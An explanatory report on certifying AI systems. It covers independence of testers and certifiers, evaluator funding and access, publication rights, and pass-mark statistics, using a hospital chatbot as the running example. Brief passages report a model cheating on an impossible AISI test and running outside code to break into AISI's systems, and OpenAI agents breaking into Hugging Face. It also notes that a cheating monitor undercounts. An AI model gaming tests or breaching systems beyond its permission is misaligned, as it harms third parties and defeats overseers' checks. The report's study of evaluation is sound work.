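M is a fixed product of small primes, and only k and a vary. The pattern left so little randomness that an attacker could work out the secret key from the public one. For a common key length of 1,024 bits, this took less than three months on one processor core. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

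Devices with the flaw had held high-level Common Criteria certificates since at least 2012, and some had also passed the American validation for cryptography. Infineon had kept its method secret, so hardly anyone outside the certification process could examine it. The researchers found the weakness by studying the keys the chips produced. Two organisations that judge the same documents against the same criteria can make the same error as easily as two colleagues can. The error also spread through the certificates, because a card maker that built on a certified chip could rely on the chip's evaluation instead of repeating it.

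### A public certifier

Many Common Criteria certifiers are government agencies, and in some American schemes the certifier is always a government agency. Accredited private laboratories test cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report and issue the validation. For the encryption algorithms themselves, a NIST server generates the test questions and checks the answers, so the laboratory has no say over the questions or the grading. This is possible because each question has one correct answer.

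Voting machine certification works in a similar way. The US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, approves the laboratory's test plan before testing starts, then reads the report and decides whether to certify the machine. Approving the plan first lets the certifier notice a missing kind of test while someone can still add it. The commission also kept out Ciber, a laboratory that had tested most of the country's electronic voting machines under an older system. Ciber had not followed its own quality procedures and could not document that it had carried out all the required tests, which nobody could have learned from the test reports alone.

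A public certifier has no customers to lose by refusing a certificate, but its weakness is capacity. In recent years vendors have often waited more than a year for a cryptographic validation, and by the time it arrives they may be selling a newer version. A wait that long would make a certificate useless for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months. An understaffed regulator can also hand the work back to industry, as the FAA did, so a law that creates a public certifier also needs to fund its engineers.

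### What AI certificates offer so far

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have one, according to CEPA, a policy research center. To get it, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The certificate doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

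ISO/IEC 42006, a standard from July 2025, sets the rules for those who issue these certificates. ISO (2025) describes it as building on ISO/IEC 17021-1. Different people therefore carry out the audit and decide whether to certify, but they normally belong to one private firm. The final draft (ISO, 2025) also has sections on conflicts of interest and the certification decision, and a mandatory annex on audit time. A minimum audit time makes it harder for certifiers to compete by doing less work. But the audit covers the company's procedures, so nobody under this arrangement has to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

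The British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, announced three more AI assurance schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them.

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, the provider's quality system and, where applicable, the model and its data | Help with preparation for now; formal EU certification has to wait until BSI becomes a designated body |
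| Applications built on language models | Answers, for correctness, factual consistency, relevance and toxicity, among other things | An evaluation with results, strengths and areas for improvement |
| Risk management for one AI product | How the developer identifies, controls and manages the product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

The hospital's chatbot would fit the second scheme, which tests the finished application, including the developer's own data and safeguards, but gives no certificate. The third scheme offers a certificate, but for how the developer manages risk, with no stated pass mark for dangerous replies. A developer that bought both could truthfully advertise that BSI had tested its chatbot and certified its risk management, and a hurried buyer might conclude that BSI had certified the test result. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for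 Large Language Models* could encourage this mistake by inviting customers to "prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted", which test results cannot do.

An older BSI service does combine testing and certifying. In January 2026 iVolution received BSI's AI Performance Mark of Trust for its system LAIM, after BSI assessed the system and confirmed its performance figures. BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) says the mark shows that the system performs as reported, which leaves the buyer to decide whether the reported figures are good enough. It also says the mark verifies that systems "are not influenced by AI bias", which would require a passing threshold. The announcement does not mention whether the people who tested LAIM also decided on the mark. BSI may well separate the two roles, since product certifiers routinely do, but a buyer should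 ask BSI whether it does.

In Germany, the TÜV inspection companies will begin regular operation of a joint AI certification program in 2027, after trials with partners that include the police of Baden-Württemberg (ap Verlag, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*). The TÜV AI.Lab, which the companies founded, drafts the test requirements with input from the companies' experts (*TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*). This probably produces more workable criteria than outsiders would write, but it also gives the firms that will sell the certificates influence over how hard it is to get one.

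How far apart the measurer and the certifier are matters little if the certifier has to take the developer's word for the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much they depend on the developer, using four assurance levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception. It treats the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. A separate certifier at the first level may therefore know less than one who works closely with the measurer and watched the tests.

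### The objection that only the testers understand the tests

People who test AI models often doubt that anyone else can judge the results. Two teams can get very different scores from one model because one is better at prompting it, and a summary of 1,000 conversations leaves out most of what the graders noticed. A certifier who reads only the report may accept a bad test or reject a good one. The FAA's poor understanding of MCAS is an example of what can happen when a certifier is too far from the work.

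The same case also shows the limits of the objection. Some Boeing employees understood the problems but the FAA did not hear about them, and knowledge helps the public only if the people who have it are willing to act on it.

An outside certifier can be less accurate than the tester's colleague and still help let fewer unsafe systems through. If a tester and a like-minded colleague each miss 10% of unsafe systems and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, 5.5% get past both. An outsider who understands the tests less well might miss 20%, but if the correlation with the tester's errors is only 0.1, 3.2% get past both. The outsider would have to miss about 40% before this pair did as badly as the two colleagues. The calculation leaves out safe systems that a confused outsider would reject, and there could be many of them.

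A certifier can also learn about the tests without running them. According to European Accreditation's *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer* (2019), someone who only watches an evaluation may normally still review it under ISO/IEC 17065, but not if they give the evaluators advice or an opinion. For the chatbot, the certifier could sit with the doctors while they grade, read a few hundred replies in full and question the graders afterwards. If the testers still can't explain to a competent outsider why their result supports the claim, the hospital has little reason to rely on that result.

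### A rule for choosing

The right distance depends mainly on how much harm a wrong certificate could do and how easily someone else could repeat the measurement. If the measurement is easy to repeat, the certifier can get its own evidence and has less need to trust the measurer. If nobody can repeat it, the certificate depends on what the original measurers did, so it matters much more who employed and observed them.

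| | Results are easy to repeat | Results are hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **A mistake does limited, reversible harm** | Different people in one body, who rerun a sample | Different people in one body, with the reviewer watching the test |
| **A mistake does severe or lasting harm** | Different organisations, with the certifier running its own fresh questions | Different organisations, with the certifier approving the plan and attending the test; a public certifier if the people at risk had no say in using the system |

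Separate units inside the developer do not appear in the table because they are no substitute for an outside certifier. They are still useful as an earlier filter, especially if someone outside the project sets their members' pay.

An AI test can be easy to repeat and still give a different result. If the laboratory finds 0.6% dangerous replies and the certifier finds 1.2% in 1,000 fresh questions, both may have worked honestly, because chance alone can produce a gap of that size. Regrading the laboratory's original replies avoids this problem and checks the graders more precisely, but it cannot reveal questions the laboratory failed to ask. The certifier also needs lasting access to the exact version of the model that the laboratory tested. Without it, the test can no longer be repeated once the developer replaces the model.

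By this rule, the hospital's chatbot belongs in the lower left of the table. A wrong dose can kill, but anyone with access can put new questions to the chatbot for a modest sum. The hospital should look for a certifier that is separate from the laboratory and free to ask its own questions, but it doesn't need a government agency. A test of whether an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon belongs in the lower right. The test may need rare experts, secret material and a version of the model without safeguards that is available outside the company for only a few days. The people at risk never chose to use the model, so a public certifier is justified despite its delays, provided that it has enough staff of its own to sit in on the tests.

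## Deciding who pays, who appoints and who may publish

Suppose a laboratory tests the hospital's chatbot and a separate certifier asks its own questions. If the developer hires and pays both and can drop either next year, both have the same reason to pass the chatbot.

If the laboratory and the certifier each miss 10% of unsafe systems by honest mistake, and the laboratory also hides 30% of the failures it finds, an honest certifier running a fresh test would let 3.7% of unsafe systems through. If the certifier also hides 30% of the failures it finds, independently of the laboratory, 13.7% get through, more than the 10% a single honest check would miss. In practice, both would probably be lenient with the same systems, those of the developers that bring in the most business. If both always pass the same 30% of unsafe systems, nearly 31% get certificates, which is not much better than the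 37% that get through when the certifier only reads the laboratory's report.

A developer can put pressure on its assessors through money, appointments, access and control over what they publish.

| Decision | Most control for the developer | Some control | Least control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer pays after seeing the result | The developer pays a fixed fee in advance | A common fund, a public budget or the buyer pays |
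| Who appoints | The developer chooses and can switch at will | The developer chooses from an approved list, for a fixed term | Another body assigns the assessor |
| What the assessor can see | The developer decides case by case | A contract fixes the versions, the days and the staff to interview | A law or a condition of sale gives a right of access |
| Who may publish | The developer approves the text | The developer may remove confidential details, and the assessor marks the gaps | The assessor publishes, and an independent person rules on disputed secrets |

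Changing one of these arrangements does not change the others. A laboratory that works for free still needs the developer to give it access, and one with full access may still need permission to publish.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest experiment on these questions, run over two years with the pollution regulator of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to file a yearly audit by a firm that they choose and pay. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Despite these rules, a plant could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it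 would usually cost to take the required measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment:** the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random.
- **Central pay:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
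- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at the same places for a random 20% of readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

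| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | 5% |

Auditors in the old system seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspicious. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from firms changing their behavior and not just from choosing better firms.

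About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator mainly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings many times over the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

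The researchers tested all four changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the results can't be credited to any single change. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it was not assigned to auditors at random. Back-checks may have helped too, since auditors who had recently had one at an old-system plant reported more accurately at such plants.

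Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If auditors were not assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them customers. If the fee were too low, an honest auditor could not afford to measure. A regulator or industry that copies only the cheapest of the four changes should therefore not expect an 80% improvement.

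Back-checks would be the hardest part of the method to apply to AI. The colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between readings suggested a false report. With a chatbot, chance alone can produce a wide gap between two honest tests. A fair accuracy bonus would have to be based on many audits, or on a second grading of the same replies. The experiment also drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and the regulator could penalise plants. It had cut off utilities at about one in ten of them the year before. A more accurate report on an AI model may change very little if nobody can penalise the model's developer.

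### Credit raters and expert witnesses

Companies that sell bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Before 2008, sellers of complicated mortgage bonds could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, a practice called rating shopping. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Honest raters would also have made many mistakes in a housing crash, so this figure does not show how much harm the payment system did.

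Duflo and colleagues cite two comparisons between raters. Griffin and Tang found that, inside one agency, the team monitoring old ratings judged more accurately than the team rating new deals for customers, and that the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

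The evidence on rating shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that slices of mortgage-backed securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if sellers published only the most favorable rating. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, who studied bundles of debt called CDOs, found that triple-A slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. They concluded that each agency had relaxed its judgment to match a more lenient competitor. Agencies that are separate firms with separate models can still make the same mistake because they want the same customers.

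In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that they would charge upfront for their ratings. Charging upfront weakens the link between the fee and a favorable rating, but the seller still picks the agency.

An assessor may also lean towards a client without any agreement about the result. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the risk that sex offenders would reoffend. The experts believed that a state agency was reviewing a large batch of cases, and they met a real attorney before scoring (Association for Psychological Science, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*). They all got the same four files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

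Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The difference was as large as 0.85 standard deviations, enough to put the average prosecution-side score above about 80% of the defense-side scores if scores follow a bell curve. The researchers decided which side each expert believed had hired them. This makes the bias clearer than it would be in ordinary court records, where lawyers may have hired experts who already agreed with them. Not every expert showed the bias, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, it was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring tools.

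Paying an AI assessor a fixed fee in advance may therefore not be enough to make it impartial. Detailed grading rules, such as a written list of what counts as dangerous advice about blood thinners, should help because they leave less room for the grader's sympathies. A court at least has experts on both sides, but in the hospital's case only the developer has an assessor, unless the hospital hires one for the patients.

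### Who pays and appoints AI evaluators

The nonprofit METR says of its evaluations for AI companies, "We do not accept compensation for this work." It says it is funded mainly by donations and cannot accept any from employees of the leading AI companies. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it makes significant free use of the companies' models, and in a disclosure that NPR quotes, it acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

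Other evaluators think they should charge. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls for fair compensation, as in larger and more established industries. Evaluators that don't charge need other funding, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes donations as unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of assessors. A donor who fears AI might also prefer alarming results, just as a developer might prefer reassuring ones, though there is no evidence that such a preference has affected METR's findings.

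Developers also choose their evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. This arrangement resembles Enron's purchase of auditing and consulting from one firm, although Accenture's evaluators may well be stricter than the comparison suggests.

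On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first evaluators inside the company. Goodfire's role shows how easily an assessor can end up helping the developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help debug them, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This may make the models safer, and Goodfire will publish what it discovers. But if Goodfire later judged the safety of a model it had helped debug, it would be reviewing its own work.

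### Access as a reward

An evaluator that refuses money can still lose access to the next model. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two laws on AI auditors, has heard from evaluators that they need to be careful so that the companies will "let us back in". This is second-hand, and she named none of the evaluators. METR's disclosure about cordial relations is first-hand evidence of this incentive, but not evidence that METR has softened a finding.

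Access is also often too short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. AEF-1, the standard for transparent independent assessments, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

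OpenAI's new arrangement improves on this but falls short of what the company promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI selects the employees they can speak with. If any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story that HeadTopics reposted, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

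Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article quotes the assessors' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors may ask to speak with employees who are not on the list, and will see some of its most sensitive tools and models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's acting without being legally required to, but considers the result much weaker than Altman's pledge.

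#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

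Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email, which she could still do because of earlier work.

OpenAI denies that it fired any of the three for raising concerns. It says they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

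Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would pull back from METR. It did not pull back completely, since it named METR as one of its four assessors the following month. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be less willing to speak to evaluators. Written rules on what staff may share, with whom, and who decides unclear cases would protect both the employee and the company's secrets. The three researchers asked for well-defined procedures of this kind in their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

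### Who may publish

Developers have some good reasons to read a report before the public does, because they can correct mistakes, repair a dangerous flaw and remove details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But a company that can delay a report indefinitely can in effect block it, so the contract has to set a time limit.

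Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes them, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not to request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are better for readers than the approval right OpenAI had over METR's GPT-5 report in 2025. But an employee's warning about something Apollo cannot verify may never reach the public.

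METR obtained somewhat stronger terms for its risk report on four companies. According to METR, the companies could approve the release of their non-public evidence but had no editorial control. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have since signed a letter on standards for independent evaluators. The signatories urge companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control, and to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. A columnist in Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. Neither statement specifies who decides whether to publish a finding that a company says is too dangerous to release. The columnist proposes an independent reviewer with security expertise and a public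 record of any material disagreement.

Even when evaluators have full editorial control, a developer can shop for a favorable assessment. It could hire five evaluators under contracts that let it end the work early, and mention only the one that finished with good results. A public register of every assessment, with an entry made before testing starts, would show how many others had begun. The hospital could ask the developer for a list of all its assessments, including those that ended without a report.

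### Remedies and their objections

Most proposals concern money and appointments, which leaves access and publication to be settled separately.

| Remedy | Takes payment away from the developer? | Takes appointment away? | Secures access? | Secures publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Yes, in part | Yes, if the fund chooses | No | Only if its rules say so |
| Assignment by a third body | No | Yes | No | No |
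| Public funding | Yes | Yes, if an agency chooses | Only with legal powers | Depends on the agency |
| Insurers as payers | Yes | Usually | Partly, since they can refuse cover | No |
| Cooling-off periods | No | No | No | No |

**Pooled funds.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that the largest AI companies each pay 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI into a common fund, about $10 million to $50 million a year per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants governments to contribute as well, to avoid repeating the mistakes of bond ratings. Anthropic has endorsed pooling.

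Companies still supply the money, so if payment is voluntary, they can threaten to leave when the fund appoints someone strict. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, to start the fund. Those companies would then have a say in its first rules. A compulsory fee like the one that pays for American accounting standards would be safer. Competitors that pool money may also face antitrust problems, which is one reason to have an outside nonprofit manage the fund.

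**Assignment by a third body.** A regulator or nonprofit could choose the assessor by lot, as in Gujarat. This removes the reward for a lenient reputation, but there may be few assessors to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and only some of them can test for risks such as biological ones. Assessors also need time to learn a company's systems, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in complex settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for auditors, and groups of auditors who pool their skills. Both could be combined with assignment.

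**Public funding.** A publicly funded assessor doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it does depend on the government. Politicians can cut its budget, as they did for the American audit inspectors. The government may also want a national company to succeed, or may buy its products. Public funding does not guarantee access to models either. Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of the testing of Mythos 5.1.

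An insurer that pays for harm loses money if an assessor passes a dangerous system, so it has a reason to want accurate assessments. Koivula and Tlaie point to the origins of Germany's TÜV companies. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Boiler explosions were local and frequent enough to price, but a fault in a widely used AI model could harm people in many countries at once, and insurers have little experience of such losses. Insurers also count only harm that someone can claim for. If a patient cannot prove that a chatbot caused an injury, the insurer has no reason to pay for better tests, so Koivula and Tlaie also want clear liability laws.

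**Cooling-off periods.** A waiting period between working for a developer and working for its assessor makes it harder to reward a friendly report with a job offer. It doesn't address shares that former employees keep, which Koivula and Tlaie count as a separate conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, objects that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had dealings with the companies. A long ban could leave only assessors who don't understand the systems. For now, it seems better to bar people from assessing a company they recently worked for or still hold shares in, but let them assess its competitors if they disclose the connection.

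Kokotajlo thinks only a legal mandate will correct the imbalance of power. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that under a mandate companies tend to do the minimum the law requires, and that assessors may find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan believes strong requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Evidence from Gujarat supports parts of both views. Plants there were already legally required to get audits, but the audits were worthless until an experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

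The hospital can change some of this without a new law, because the developer wants its business. It could ask the developer to pay a fixed fee in advance to a hospital association, which would then choose the laboratory and the certifier. The contract could guarantee the laboratory access to the exact version on sale and let it publish after the developer has had 30 days to correct errors and fix faults. A developer might refuse these terms from one small hospital and sell its chatbot elsewhere, so hospitals would do better to agree on them together.

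## Turning test results into a certification decision

Suppose the hospitals agree on terms, and their association hires a laboratory to test the patient chatbot and a separate certifier to decide whether it meets the 1% limit. The certificate then depends on what the laboratory and the certifier give each other, and when. If the laboratory sends only a percentage, the certifier has nothing to judge. If the certifier picks the pass mark after seeing the percentage, it can reach any decision it likes.

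### Settling the terms before the test

The certifier first writes down the criteria: what counts as dangerous advice, which kinds of question the test must include and in what proportions, how many questions the laboratory will ask, and how many dangerous replies the chatbot may give. The laboratory comments on whether it can test all this, and both sign the document before testing begins. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set itself the similar goal of defining in advance which results would cross a threshold. Developers often leave this open, a complaint thezvi makes about both Anthropic's cybersecurity threshold for Mythos 5.2 and its biology threshold.

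Guidance for testers does not set the pass mark either. *Best Practice*, from the ten-government International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should state why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring before they run anything. But it does not cover how to interpret results, so a laboratory could follow it completely and still not know whether 0.25% is a pass.

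The network also accepts that graders may need to revise their scoring rules after reading some early replies, as long as they record each change and its effect. A pilot reconciles this with fixed criteria. The doctors grade about 50 practice replies, find they disagree about whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" is adequate advice for chest pain, and ask the certifier to settle it. Everyone then freezes the rules before the real test, and the practice replies don't count toward its result.

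The document also has to identify the exact system. In May 2026, a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model). In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that this checkpoint solved a simulated network attack that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A buyer who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could not have told whether the results described the launch version or the newer checkpoint. For the chatbot, the document should include the dated version of the underlying model, the developer's standing instructions to it, the documents it can consult, and its filters and settings.

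The certifier needs access to the configuration that was tested. Simula found that some of the headline results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depend on internal testing frameworks or on configurations that the public cannot use. Nobody outside the company could repeat those tests, however carefully the card described them.

### What the laboratory hands over

According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and the economy (ISED), a useful report covers the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings, the uncertainty, the known limitations, and any conflicts of interest. ISED illustrates the uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87% may not mean that the rival is better.

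ISED would keep some material from the public, such as questions that later models might train on, and share more with trusted parties. The certifier has to be one of those parties, because it needs every question, reply and grade, as well as the runs that crashed or that the laboratory threw away. For example, a laboratory might start 412 conversations, lose 12 to a server fault, and report one dangerous reply in the remaining 400. If the chatbot had also given dangerous advice in one of the 12 before the fault, it would have failed twice.

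Discarded runs can be the most informative part of a test. AISI once set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. A laboratory could reasonably have marked the run invalid and left it out of the score, and a certifier who saw only the score would not have known about the attempt.

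### One dangerous reply in 400

The laboratory finds one dangerous reply in 400 questions and correctly reports a rate of 0.25%. The certifier requires 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%. It refuses the certificate because one dangerous reply in 400 is not enough evidence for that confidence.

Both are right, because the laboratory reports what it observed and the certifier has to consider what else could have produced it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing at most one dangerous reply in n questions is

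(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

With n = 400, this chance falls to 5% when p, the rate of dangerous advice, is about 1.18%. The upper bound is therefore about 1.2%, which is over the limit. The developer's result from the start, six dangerous replies in 1,000, has almost the same upper bound, although its measured rate is more than twice as high.

The same formula gives the number of questions a test needs. With no dangerous replies, the certifier needs 0.99^n to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 questions. With one dangerous reply it takes 473, so the laboratory was 73 questions short.

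| Questions asked | Most dangerous replies allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.25% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 47% | 17% |
| 473 | 1 | 67% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 89% | 28% |
| 3,000 | 20 | over 99% | 73% |

In every row, a chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The larger tests mainly help developers whose chatbots are safe. With a test of only 299 questions, a chatbot has less than a 50% chance of being certified even if its true rate is a quarter of the limit.

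The developer will be tempted to ask for 73 more questions, but the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the decision to add questions depends on the earlier results. Suppose a chatbot passes after 299 clean replies, and otherwise the test continues to 473 questions with one failure allowed in total. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% then passes 7.6% of the time, and each further extension raises that figure. Statistical methods exist for tests that can stop early, with stricter pass marks at each stage, but the certifier has to choose one beforehand. The certifier could also have planned from the start to add 200 questions of its own and pool the results. One dangerous reply in 600 would have given an upper bound of about 0.8%, and the chatbot would have passed.

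All these figures assume that each question is a separate draw from what patients ask. Suppose the laboratory used 100 questions and asked each of them four times. If the chatbot nearly always handles the same question the same way, the 400 trials carry little more information than 100. Even with no dangerous replies, the upper bound would be about 3%. If the hospital also wants the same confidence about children's doses alone, the laboratory needs at least 299 questions about them.

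### Regrading a sample blind

The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every dangerous reply. If the laboratory used an AI grader that catches only 80% of them, the grader may have missed other failures besides the one reported, and the upper bound rises from 1.18% to about 1.5% (1.18 ÷ 0.8). Even with no reported failures, the laboratory would need 373 questions instead of 299.

Running the same grader again would give the same 0.25%. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, describes the same problem with the Hubble Space Telescope. The telescope's main mirror was the wrong shape by just over two microns, which blurred its pictures. NASA's contractor missed the error before launch because the instrument used to check the mirror was out of adjustment and no effective independent check followed.

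For the chatbot, doctors can check the grader independently by reading replies without knowing what it decided. Because so few of the 400 test replies are dangerous, the certifier can add known dangerous ones. It might collect 50 from earlier versions of the chatbot, or have doctors write them, and shuffle them with 150 ordinary replies. The grader and two doctors then mark all 200 separately. If the doctors call 50 replies dangerous and the grader flags only 40 of those, the grader has caught 80% of the dangerous replies.

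That estimate is uncertain. A grader that catches only 70% of dangerous replies could still flag 40 out of 50 with a little luck, and at that catch rate the upper bound would be about 1.7%. Dangerous replies that doctors invent may also be cruder than the chatbot's real mistakes, so the grader could do worse in practice than on the shuffled set. AISI had the same problem with an automatic monitor for cheating by AI models. It tested the monitor on examples identified by hand, but still reports its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

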